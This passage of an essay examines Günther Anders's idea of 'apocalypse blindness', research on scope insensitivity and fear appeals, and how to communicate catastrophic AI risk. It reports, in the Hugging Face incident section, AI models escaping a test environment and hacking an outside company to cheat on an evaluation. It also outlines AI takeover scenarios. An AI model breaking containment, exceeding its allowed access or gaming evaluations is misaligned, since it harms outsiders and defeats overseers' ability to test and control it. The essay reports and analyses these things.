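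A more recent experiment tested the effect of information about nuclear winter, the worldwide cold and famine that could follow if smoke from burning cities blocked the sunlight. In January 2023 Paul Ingram, of the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, surveyed 3,000 people in Britain and the United States. They read fictional news reports of a Russian nuclear attack in Ukraine, then said whether the West should respond with nuclear weapons. Half had also seen graphics about nuclear winter, and in this half support for nuclear retaliation was 16 per cent lower in the United States and 13 per cent lower in Britain. Because fewer than about one in five people supported retaliation to begin with, the graphics changed the answers of perhaps three people in a hundred.

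Ingram also found that few people had heard much about nuclear winter, so his graphics probably told many respondents for the first time that a distant nuclear war could starve them too. They may have changed their minds out of self-interest, without becoming any more able to feel for billions of people. The survey measured support immediately afterwards, so it is unclear whether those three people in a hundred would have given the same answer a month later.

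### Acting without the feeling

Several writers have concluded that people should act on large catastrophes without waiting to feel their size. In the essay *On Caring* (2014), Nate Soares, who went on to lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, admits that he cannot feel the size of large numbers. He imagines one bird covered in oil, asks how much saving it would be worth to him, and multiplies by the number of birds. The result is far greater than anything he feels. Soares concludes that his "care-o-meter" is broken at that scale and that he should trust the multiplication. He argues that people who care about the world can act on its largest problems without a feeling to match, just as brave people do the right thing while they are afraid.

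In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom argues that empathy, by which he means feeling what another person feels, works like a spotlight, lighting up one person and leaving everyone else in the dark. He describes an experiment by Daniel Batson in which people read about Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness, and could move her up a waiting list for treatment, ahead of children who needed it more. Most of those who had tried to imagine her feelings moved her up, compared with about a third of the others. On this view, stretching the imagination could make decisions worse, because people would stretch it towards whichever victim was in front of them. Bloom recommends compassion, a cooler concern for people's welfare, and reasoning about what would help.

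But multiplication alone does not seem to move many people. Coleman and colleagues' short training in multiplication did not lead people to give preventing extinction a higher priority. Soares was writing for readers who already wanted to do the most good they could. Someone without that wish can do the multiplication and carry on as before, much like the people Anders described in 1956.

Slovic's answer is to make good decisions depend less on people's feelings at the time. At the end of his 2007 paper on genocide, he argued that since moral intuition fails when there are many victims, people should use moral argument to set up laws and institutions that commit them to act. Some institutions already do this for smaller numbers. The US Department of Transportation assigns the same value to every death that a safety rule would prevent. Its valuations therefore follow the proportional curve,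 with a rule that saves a thousand lives worth ten times as much as one that saves a hundred, whether or not officials feel that difference.

Genocide is a harder case, because a convention against it had been in force since 1951 and did not save the people of Rwanda. In the spring of 1994, American officials spoke of "acts of genocide" because they feared that calling it genocide would oblige them to act. A law can make a decision independent of an official's compassion only if someone enforces it. Slovic presented the convention's failures as a reason to design better institutions.

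### How Anders might have replied

Bloom and Soares wrote after Anders's death, so any reply from him has to be reconstructed from his own texts. He would probably have distrusted the multiplication first. Fadabini's *Günther Anders et l’imagination morale* describes Anders's remedy for apathy as an appeal to imagination rather than to reason. In his own book, Anders gives an example of calculation replacing moral judgment. He wrote that during the Korean War, the American government handed General Douglas MacArthur's plans for a wider war to an "electric brain". The machine could process only quantities, so its operators entered dead people and ruined countries as profits or losses and did not ask whether the war would be just. The calculation came out against the war. Anders thought this result was very lucky, but he considered the procedure a humiliation for humanity.

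The story is very doubtful as history, since President Truman made the decision and dismissed MacArthur. It also only partly succeeds as an objection to Soares, who first makes a moral judgement about what one bird's life is worth to him and then uses arithmetic to extend it. But Anders would have been right to worry about officials who inherit the figures and never make the judgement themselves.

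Anders could have answered Slovic that institutions let people stop thinking. In the *Commandments*, he blamed the inability to fear partly on the belief that every problem belongs to some specialist department. Eberhart's respondent who let the government worry about the bomb had an institution to rely on, which helped him not to care.

Anders also denied that any treaty could end the nuclear danger for good. Governments might stop the tests, then stop production, and finally destroy every bomb, but people would still know how to build them. He concluded that the danger can be removed "only by daily repeated acts", which require a firm resolve never to use the weapon. This is a good argument against signing a treaty and then forgetting about it, but a weaker one for stretching the imagination, because inspectors can also work daily, and a country that has to rebuild its bombs from blueprints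 needs months, during which others could stop it.

According to Munster and Sylvest, Anders placed his hope for emancipation in nurturing the imagination, and that was certainly his emphasis. Yet his practical advice often did not depend on imagination. In one of the commandments, he tells readers to judge their instruments rather than their motives, since a high official in the atomic field who searched his conscience in the usual way would hardly find anything evil there. He ends the 1956 essay by calling for a public oath never to help make, test or use the bomb, even indirectly or under pressure. He hoped that so many people would take the oath that anyone who refused would look like a strike-breaker.

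An oath of that kind is a small institution. It works like the monthly donations that continued after attention to the photograph of Alan Kurdi faded, because a person makes the commitment while the feeling is strong and can keep it on days when he feels nothing. Soares and Slovic could accept such an oath without changing their views, but they would still dispute Anders's belief that people had to be frightened before they would swear it.

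## Does fear lead to action?

Anders wanted to frighten people because he expected frightened people to act. In thesis 13 of the "Theses for the Atomic Age", he turned his demand for more imagination into a demand for more fear. He wrote that to imagine nothingness in concrete terms is to fear it, so people who widen their imagination increase their capacity to be afraid. He told readers to have the courage to be frightened and to frighten others too, a rule that the Brooklyn Rail quotes in English as "Frighten thy neighbor as thyself."

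Anders wanted people to feel a "fearless" fear, so that nobody keeps quiet to avoid being called a coward. It should be "stirring" and, in the translation used in Real Life's *Balance of Terrors*, "drive us into the streets instead of under cover". It should also be "loving", felt for everyone, including future generations, and not only for oneself. In the "Commandments", he also wrote that people should force themselves to feel as much fear as the size of the danger calls for. He thought everyone had the same right and duty to raise the alarm, even at the risk of becoming a "laughing stock".

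Anders's claim that fear leads to action is partly true by definition. If someone is terrified of nuclear war and stays in bed, Anders can say that it was the wrong kind of fear. To test the claim, researchers have to frighten people first and then see what they do. If Anders was right, frightening messages should make people act, and more frightening messages should make them act more. The action should include public protest, and it should continue, since he thought the danger would never go away.

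### Threat and efficacy

Most research on frightening messages concerns health, and much of it draws on a model that the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. In her model, people who feel seriously threatened consider whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). If they believe both, they try to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. If not, they try to control their fear instead. They may then avoid the subject, play it down or reject the message, as *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* (2026) summarises the model.

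This counts against Anders's warnings, which describe a great threat and give readers little reason to think they can reduce it. He told readers that their efforts might make no progress, that no treaty would end the danger for good and that nobody was competent to control the bomb. If Witte's model is right, many of them probably stopped reading, and the people who called out "I know, I know!" were probably frightened already and needed something to do.

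Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, tested this and other theories in a meta-analysis of 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Each study compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a less frightening one or none, and measured their attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The effect size, d, is the difference between the two groups, measured in standard deviations.

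| Comparison | Effect (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All frightening messages | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 |
| Message includes an efficacy statement | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Message has no efficacy statement | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Message recommends a one-time act | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Message recommends a repeated act | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 |
| High fear compared with moderate fear | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 |

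An effect of 0.29 means that the average person in the more frightened group scored higher than about 61 per cent of the comparison group, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. So frightening people works on average, though not very strongly.

Witte's model was partly right. Messages with an efficacy statement had about twice the effect of messages without one, but even those without one moved people slightly in the intended direction. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which frightening messages reliably backfired. This gives Anders's view some support, although the average effect can be positive even if some people turned away.

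There is less support for Anders's view that people should feel a fear as large as the apocalypse. In the 21 samples that included at least three levels of fear, high fear had no more effect than moderate fear. If the same is true of nuclear war, people who make themselves feel that much fear will be more miserable than people who are moderately worried, but no more active. The estimate is imprecise, though, and no experiment has produced fear on the scale Anders had in mind.

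The same data include a small 1965 experiment by Powell that bears on "loving" fear. Frightening men about a threat to their families moved their attitudes towards the message's recommendation (0.84). A threat to the nation had almost no effect (0.01), and a threat to the men themselves moved their attitudes away from the recommendation (−0.52). Each figure comes from fewer than thirty people, so these results may easily be due to chance. If they are not, people can fear for others quite readily, but only when those others are few and close to them.

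Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated the two kinds of efficacy in a meta-analysis of 158 comparisons. Fear appeals had an effect of 0.35 when they included a statement that the recommended action works, and 0.18 when they didn't. Telling people that they were able to take the action made no difference (0.29 with such a statement and 0.31 without). This makes sense for political action, because almost anybody can join a march, but people doubt whether marching achieves anything. Many of the unworried Americans in Eberhart's 1946 surveys expressed a similar doubt about whether worrying achieves anything.

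### How far the health studies reach

Of the 248 samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues collected, 202 concerned health, and the participants were 23 years old on average. Researchers had asked most of them to read a leaflet or watch a film about topics such as smoking or cancer. Bigsby and Albarracín found an effect of only 0.06 for messages about the environment or society, the topics closest to Anders's concerns. But that figure comes from only eleven comparisons, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no reliable difference between topics, so it is too early to say that fear doesn't lead to action on topics other than health.

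Evidence about behaviour is also thin. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) reviewed 54 articles and found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the frightening material made no difference. An earlier meta-analysis by Peters and colleagues, which Bigsby and Albarracín cite, found no reliable effect on behaviour in eight comparisons.

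Researchers often don't measure fear. They usually vary how frightening the message is and infer how afraid people felt. In the 71 samples where they did ask, the messages raised reported fear by a full standard deviation, but shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by only about 0.30 standard deviations.

These disagreements are old and extend to the institutions that write the warnings. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* (2021), the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) favours frightening messages, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective. I think the meta-analyses support the CDC's view for a vaccination or a medical test, where one visit to a clinic deals with the problem. An individual has no comparable step to take against nuclear war.

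### Fear about the climate

Climate change is a closer comparison, because nobody can solve it alone and most of the benefit of any one person's action goes to other people. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven ways of motivating people on 59,440 participants in 63 countries. One aimed to arouse negative emotions. The control group read a passage of literature.

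Gloomy messages increased people's willingness to share a post about the climate by 12.1 per cent, more than any other approach tested. This is weak support for Anders, who told frightened people to frighten others, because the post explained how much eating less meat and dairy reduces emissions and was unlikely to send anyone into the streets to protest.

Participants could also do a more tedious task. For each page of numbers they searched for certain combinations, up to eight pages, the researchers paid for a tree to be planted. None of the eleven methods increased the number of trees, and arousing negative emotions appeared to reduce it. The methods that reduced planting also took the longest, so some participants may have run out of patience, but the researchers adjusted for the time taken and still found that some methods reduced planting. The material meant to arouse negative emotions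 also lowered support for climate policies among people who already had doubts about climate change. This is the clearest sign of a backfire in any of these studies, and it affected the people whom a warning most needs to persuade.

Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised support for policy the most, by 2.6 per cent, and it worked on almost everyone, from firm believers to most sceptics. The exercise comes close to the concern for "neighbours in time" that Anders wanted. But the effect was small, and the letter-writers planted fewer trees too.

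Fear did better in a later experiment. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 ways of motivating climate action among 7,624 American adults. People's intentions to act increased most when they imagined themselves in a bad future that climate action could have prevented. This made them more afraid and angrier, and it raised their intentions to take collective action, such as volunteering or donating, as well as to change their own habits. Imagining a fictional character in the same kind of future had a weaker effect, and imagining a good future that climate action had brought about did not reliably increase intentions.

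That is probably the best experimental evidence for Anders's view, and it counts against the common advice to keep climate messages positive. It also fits poorly with Witte's model, because the frightening exercise did not make people think that their actions would have more impact. Information about carbon footprints did, but it did not change their intentions.

But Sinclair and colleagues measured intentions rather than actions, and people who have just spent several minutes imagining a ruined future may be reluctant to say that they will do nothing. Fear and anger also rose together, so either could have produced the result. The researchers emphasise anger, which tends to make people approach a problem, whereas fear can make them avoid it. The second most effective exercise, writing a letter to a child the participant was close to, increased anger, hope and determination.

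### How long fear lasts

The psychologist Elke Weber agrees with half of what Anders said. In *Seeing Is Believing* (2020), she argues that climate change does not arouse enough fear or dread to make people act. One of her doctoral students asked people to rate many hazards and found that climate change aroused much less dread than the average hazard, while the storms and other disasters it makes worse aroused a lot.

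Weber nevertheless thinks frightening people is a bad idea. Fear and guilt get attention, but they are so unpleasant that people want to be rid of them quickly. People therefore tend to do one thing about the danger, feel better and stop. She calls this the single-action bias and first noticed it among farmers in Illinois who were responding to the prospect of climate change. The one thing they did was not always the most useful. She recommends appealing to pride instead, and cites campaigns in which people looked forward to being part of the solution. One of these persuaded cane farmers in Queensland to help protect coral reefs.

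The meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues partly supports Weber, since frightening messages had twice as much effect on one-time acts as on repeated ones. But they still had some effect on repeated acts, so fear does motivate people over time, though weakly. Weber's evidence for pride comes partly from conservation campaigns, where people could see the birds or the reef. It is less clear what people would be proud of after thirty years without a nuclear war.

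The fading of nuclear fear after the 1963 test ban looks like the single-action bias on a national scale. The comparison is loose, because the treaty did remove much of the fallout, and people had good reason to worry less about fallout in their milk. Still, the episode shows that fear can lead to a real improvement and then fade while the larger danger remains.

If Weber is right, fear is more likely to get people to swear the oath that Anders proposed than to get them to do his daily exercises. To keep the oath for decades, people may need something else, such as colleagues who have sworn it too.

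### Those who cannot be helped

A warning about a very large catastrophe can also discourage people by reminding them how little they can do. Daniel Västfjäll, Paul Slovic and Marcus Mayorga found that people feel less good about helping someone, and are less willing to do it, when they are reminded of others they cannot help. They called this pseudoinefficacy, because the help is worth just as much to the person who receives it.

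This resembles the earlier experiment in which people gave less to Rokia when they were also told facts about millions of hungry people. If the same thing happens with catastrophes, a campaigner who stresses that a war could kill billions may make a small contribution, such as a letter to a senator, seem pointless. However, the experiments concern charity, where a child who receives food is safe whatever happens to the others. A letter to a senator helps nobody unless many other people write as well, so people may be right to feel that their own contribution is too small.

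### Into the streets or under cover

Health campaigns ask people to protect themselves, and a woman who has a cancer test after reading a frightening leaflet benefits from it directly. A protester gives up her Saturday, though the government's decision will almost certainly be the same whether or not she comes. If the protest succeeds, her neighbour who stayed at home is just as safe as she is. To join, she has to be afraid and also believe that enough others will turn up and that politicians will take notice.

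From Anders's point of view, even a message with plenty of efficacy can send people in the wrong direction. In the early 1950s Bert the Turtle, a cartoon character, taught American schoolchildren to "duck and cover" in a nuclear attack. The lesson combined a serious threat with an easy action that children could practise, which is nearly everything Witte's model recommends. Fear made the people behind the panicky requests for civil defence advice in 1961 want to do something, and many of them wanted a shelter because that was the action on offer.

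Anders's defenders can reply that he never relied on fear alone. The historian Zachary Loeb, writing in Real Life after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, argues that Anders expected people who kept the danger in mind to feel they had no choice but to act, rather than to become defeatist. Loeb points out that the people of Nineveh were saved because they listened to Jonah's warning. In the Bible, though, Nineveh's king ordered everyone to repent, and most frightened newspaper readers have less organisation to help them act.

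Loeb also says that fear is a rational response to the world as it is. Experiments on persuasion can't refute this claim, because a person may be right to fear nuclear war even if the fear never leads him to act. Anders believed both that fear was appropriate and that it would move people to act, and he could be right about the first even if he was wrong about the second.

His original audience may also have been unusual. The students who invited him to Berlin in 1959 belonged to a protest movement that had begun the year before. According to Pollmann, the Social Democratic Party at first led it under the name "The Campaign against Atomic Death", and it continued outside parliament. The students already had meetings to attend and a demand to make. Telling them to be more afraid might well have led more of them to protest, while the same advice could have left the apple picker in Eberhart's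 survey worried and unable to act on it.

According to the Brooklyn Rail, Anders called for a "product strike", in which workers would refuse to make nuclear weapons, as German workers had refused to make armaments in 1917 and 1918. A strike deals with the problem of efficacy better than a march does, because strikers can see that the factory has stopped. But few people make nuclear weapons, and those who went on strike would lose their wages.

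## Communicating catastrophic AI risk

The students who invited Anders to Berlin in 1959 already believed that a hydrogen bomb could destroy a city. People who warn about AI often face an audience that doubts the danger exists, and a method for making people feel a danger is of little use until they believe it is real.

### How AI differs from the bomb

Campaigners against the bomb could point to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) add that many millions of people had lived through the bombing of other cities in the Second World War, so nuclear war was never wholly abstract to them. They also say that *The Day After* changed opinion and policy. That gives the film too much credit, but they are probably right that memories of bombing made nuclear war less abstract. Nuclear war still comes to mind easily. When YouGov (2025) asked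 Americans to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, 55 per cent chose nuclear war and 34 per cent chose climate change.

In the 1950s people argued about whether anyone would use the bomb, but hardly anyone disputed what it would do. People disagree about both the use and the effects of AI. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is higher because some researchers gave far higher figures than most. A newspaper reader can therefore find an expert to support almost any level of worry, from very low to very high.

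The bomb was also easy to explain, because everyone had seen something burn. To understand how AI might kill everyone, people have to follow an argument in which companies build systems more capable than any human, the systems pursue goals that nobody intended, and people notice too late to stop them. Nobody has experienced anything similar. Films such as *The Terminator* help people picture an AI takeover, but Trippenbach and colleagues worry that they also lead audiences to think of it as fiction, like supervillains. Yudkowsky had made much the same complaint about extinction in general.

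Many people also find AI useful. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, 68 per cent of Americans use it for personal purposes, up from 45 per cent in late 2024, and 31 per cent of employed adults say their job requires it. Most people's evidence about AI's safety comes from using it, and someone who has used it hundreds of times without harm may conclude that it is safe. This is poor evidence, because the warnings are mostly about more powerful systems that don't exist yet.

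### Do extinction headlines distract people?

Critics often complain that extinction warnings distract people from the harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

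The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the increase was 0.31 points and no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent fall in concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, which just missed significance after correction. The larger third experiment did not reproduce this. So the headlines changed beliefs slightly and probably didn't distract the people who read them. But a survey of the public can't show how legislators and editors, who have limited time, choose which risks to work on.

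Participants in the third experiment rated existential risks as much less likely than immediate ones such as bias and misinformation, but about equal in impact if they occurred. The similar impact ratings look like an extreme case of scope insensitivity, especially since each person rated all the statements and could compare them, but the scale may also have contributed because it stopped at ten. Somebody who gave mass unemployment a nine had only one point left for the end of humanity. Participants may also have been less dismissive of existential risks than their low likelihood ratings suggest, because the question covered only the next ten years.

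### Jobs, children and extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to talk about nearer harms instead. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to mobilise the public on AI, and their co-authors work for the communications agency Blue State and a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. Giving such advice is part of their job, which is a reason to check how much of the advice follows from their data, though not to doubt the data itself.

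In an October 2025 survey, 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages, three for each of six themes. Each of the 15 questions showed four randomly chosen messages. People picked the one most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative, and the one least likely to. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

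This method only ranks messages against one another. Every question has a winner and a loser, so one theme has to come last even if all 18 messages would lead people to protest, or if none would. The respondents were also predicting their own behaviour. The results give a campaigner who wants signatures and has room for one short message a good reason to choose jobs or children, but they don't show that extinction messages have no effect.

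Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people defend themselves against reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with anything remote from their own lives. They suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with existential risk, but acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. A simpler explanation for why people would rather sign a petition about jobs is that they think job losses are more likely.

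Their strategy also relies on the hope that public demand for action on jobs and children will lead governments to introduce safety tests before release and independent audits, which would protect against catastrophes as well. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that such a campaign could achieve age limits for chatbots and go no further. People in their focus groups cared deeply about jobs but often thought it was their own responsibility to retrain. A message about jobs may therefore outperform other messages and still lead people to retrain rather than demand government action.

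### Talks and personal stories

A longer argument can make some people more worried about extinction. On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments. Before and after the event, audience members estimated how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if its developers went largely unimpeded. Among the 89 who answered both times, the mean estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Nine of the fifteen who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

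This is weak evidence about the general public. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, there was no comparison group, and Soares was reporting on the effect of his own talk. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they were unconvinced. Still, the newcomers did not react the way people do when they reject a reminder of death.

A smaller pilot described in *Effective AI Outreach* had more dramatic results. After an average of three minutes with material on catastrophic AI risks, 79 per cent of participants said they were more concerned. But people who have just read a warning can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for, so the figure may overstate the effect.

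*The As-If Machine* (2026) tries to make distant policy risks feel close by having participants write a story about themselves with suggestions from an AI system. The stories did make the risks feel closer, but the researchers measured closeness and its supposed effect at the same time, so they cannot show that one caused the other. Each experiment also compared the stories with only one specific text.

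Making a threat feel close may not be enough to make people act. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested AI-written letters about climate change on American parents, including a version tailored to their family ties. The letters stirred the parents' emotions but did not make them more engaged in climate action. Although the experiment was about climate change, it is a good reason not to judge a warning about AI by how moved people are when they finish reading it.

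### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a controlled test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that the models did this to cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI called the episode an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

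Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in late July and again in August, in which liberals and conservatives used dials to record their reactions to a script. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script instead described the Hugging Face incident, which most participants had never heard of. Many were horrified. Engagious reports a sizable persuasive effect, because a danger that had sounded like conjecture now seemed real.

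Unsurprisingly, the executives failed to convince everyone. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74 per cent of Americans expressed little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People don't have to trust an executive's predictions to be alarmed by something that has already happened, even if, as here, they learn about it from the company responsible.

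But Engagious also changed other parts of the script. In the August version, it acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it argued that AI is dehumanising rather than that AI makes people dumber. Since Engagious did not assign people to the two scripts at random, it is unclear how much of the difference was due to the incident.

The incident makes the mechanism easier to understand. Listeners don't need a theory of unintended goals to see that a system passed a test in a way its makers had not wanted and harmed an outsider in the process.

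The story leaves out scale almost entirely. The harm was a break-in at one company. For eight billion people to die, AI systems would have to become far more powerful, act in a way that killed people, and overcome everyone's attempts to stop them. None of that follows from the incident, and a listener could reasonably conclude only that OpenAI needs a more secure test environment. *The As-If Machine* cites earlier research that found that accounts of individual cases may not change attitudes towards a wider system, and that stories work best when they stay connected to credible and typical causes.

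Some participants used films to supply the missing sense of scale, mentioning *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *Maximum Overdrive*, perhaps because the script had brought up Hollywood. Outside the focus groups, the incident's effect on public opinion is harder to detect. In September, 53 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. But that question doesn't mention catastrophe, so the incident could have changed people's minds about extinction without affecting their answers.

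Engagious also found that participants in July supported all six proposed policies, including government tests of AI systems and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 per cent of respondents wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Campaigners may therefore not need to frighten people to win their agreement, but they may still need to if they want people to care enough about the policies for it to affect how they vote.

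### One warning, rewritten four ways

The best-known extinction warning is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023. The hundreds of researchers and executives who signed it called for making the reduction of "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a YouGov poll that July, 70 per cent of American voters agreed with the statement. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports lower agreement, at 59 per cent, with 26 per cent disagreeing.

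People can agree in that way without doing or giving up anything. The sentence contains no victims, numbers, mechanism or recommended action. The table shows how it might look if it followed each of the four kinds of advice.

| Advice | The warning, rewritten | Tested on AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Anders: imagine the loss and accept the fear | "Picture your street with nobody on it, and nobody left anywhere to remember who lived there. Advanced AI could do this. Be afraid for everyone, including people not yet born, and frighten your neighbours." | Mostly inferred. Extinction headlines slightly raise belief in the danger, but those tests did not ask people to imagine the loss. |
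| Slovic: one person, then the system | "Maya is seven and is learning to swim. If people lose control of advanced AI, she could die, and so could every other child. Nobody can feel a loss that large, so support laws that make developers show their systems are safe." | Inferred from charity appeals and research on institutions. |
| Scope research: quantities side by side | "A disaster that killed one person in a hundred would kill 80 million. One that killed everyone would kill 8 billion, and nobody would be left to recover. Even a 1 per cent chance of the second means as many expected deaths as the first." | Inferred from surveys about extinction in general. |
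| Fear research: a danger and an action that works | "AI that nobody can control could kill everyone. Independent testers could catch some dangerous systems before release. Ask your representative to vote for compulsory tests." | Mostly inferred. Engagious paired dangers with policies but did not test the dangers alone. |

Anders's version requires the most effort from readers and includes the fewest actions they can take. It may suit people who already belong to a movement, but it may work less well for others because it resembles the extinction messages that did worst in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues. However, those messages were short statements that didn't try to make people imagine anything.

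The problem with the version based on Slovic's work is that Maya is an invented victim of something that hasn't happened, whereas the charity appeal presented Rokia as a real girl who was hungry at the time. Even for real victims, the identified victim effect is weak and has replicated poorly. The strong results for messages about children don't support using a single victim, because nobody compared one child with many. The second half of the message, a call for laws instead of more feeling, is probably more useful.

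Comparing quantities should help people who accept the danger but haven't thought about its size. Coleman and colleagues found that considering a threat to one city first lowered people's threshold for making extinction the top priority but didn't change how they divided resources. The comparison may also look like an attempt to win the argument by multiplication, and it won't persuade a reader who thinks that even a 1 per cent chance is absurdly high.

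The version with an action has the most support from experiments on other subjects, which found that fear appeals work better when people believe the recommended action will help. But the writer of a vaccination leaflet can cite trials of the vaccine, whereas no one can run a trial to find out whether compulsory testing prevents extinction. An honest writer can say only that testing "could catch some" dangerous systems, and that claim may be too weak to produce the benefit found in health studies.

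A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could randomly assign people to the original sentence or one of the four versions, then give them a real chance to write to a representative, and check again a month later. To learn why a version worked, they would also have to vary its parts separately, for example by keeping the danger and removing the action.

### Blind or unconvinced?

Calling people blind because they are calm about AI assumes that the danger is real, which is the point in dispute. If someone has considered the arguments and puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million, their calm follows from that estimate, which may be right. Treating their calm as a symptom of blindness also makes the theory impossible to refute, because every denial counts as further evidence for it.

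This objection is strong, but it applies to fewer people than it might seem to. At least half of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave a figure of 5 per cent or less, so a member of the public who says 2 per cent is in the same range as many researchers. But someone who really believes there is a 2 per cent chance of extinction has good reason to be concerned, unless they think nothing can be done.

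People can also disbelieve something because it frightens them, and one way to check for this is to see how they respond to evidence. The conservatives in the focus groups were unconvinced by the executives but took the danger more seriously after hearing about a real case. We would expect this if they had lacked a reason to believe. If they had been protecting themselves from a frightening idea, the real case should have made them resist harder, because it was more frightening.

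Political differences point the same way. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent. The ability to imagine catastrophe presumably did not change among liberals alone in three years, so trust, news sources and party politics are more likely explanations.

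Apocalypse blindness seems to fit some people who build AI better than it fits the public. Robert Bellafiore, in Compact, applied Anders's idea to employees of the AI companies, and it may fit their bosses too. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on AI risk, so they can't easily claim they never believed in the danger.

Anders's account of the bomb needs some adjustment before it applies to AI. He thought the bomb's makers knew what it would do but couldn't imagine it. OpenAI apparently didn't expect its models to break into Hugging Face, so its developers may have lacked the knowledge too. Imagining a disaster vividly doesn't make engineers any safer if it's the wrong disaster. For AI, research into what the systems will actually do may be more urgent than exercises to help people feel the danger.

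### How a survey could tell the difference

In a poll of 3,008 American voters in May and June 2026, 27 per cent said that AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of those polled thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue. Jain (2026) argues in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see its effects in their own lives.

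The title is too strong, because a voter can care about extinction and still put rent and healthcare first. Some of these voters may feel nothing about a danger they believe in, as Anders would expect, while others may be frightened but see no way to help. The poll cannot distinguish these two groups. "Likely" could also mean anything from a vague suspicion to near certainty, and may refer to the distant future.

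Other polls have similar limits. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73 per cent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But "concerned" can describe a belief or a feeling, so someone who loses sleep over AI and someone who has only read a worrying article might both choose it. When YouGov (2026) asked about feelings directly, 54 per cent of Americans said they were cautious about advances in AI and 47 per cent said they were concerned. However, the question was about AI in general, and people can be cautious without being afraid.

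A better survey would ask the same people separately about the probability, their feelings and whether anything would help:

| Group | Probability of catastrophe | Fear or dread | Thinks action would help | What should make a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disbelief | Very low | Little | Yes or no | Evidence that the danger is real |
| Belief without feeling | Substantial | Little | Yes or no | A vivid account of the loss |
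| Feeling without a means to act | Substantial | Strong | No | An action that could work |

In the probability question, researchers should ask for a number and give a date, such as 2050. To measure feelings, they could ask how often people had thought about the danger in the past week and how afraid they had been, rather than how concerned they were. To measure efficacy, they should ask separately whether the action would work and whether the respondent could take it. At the end, they could offer respondents a real choice, such as whether to give part of their survey payment to an AI safety organisation.

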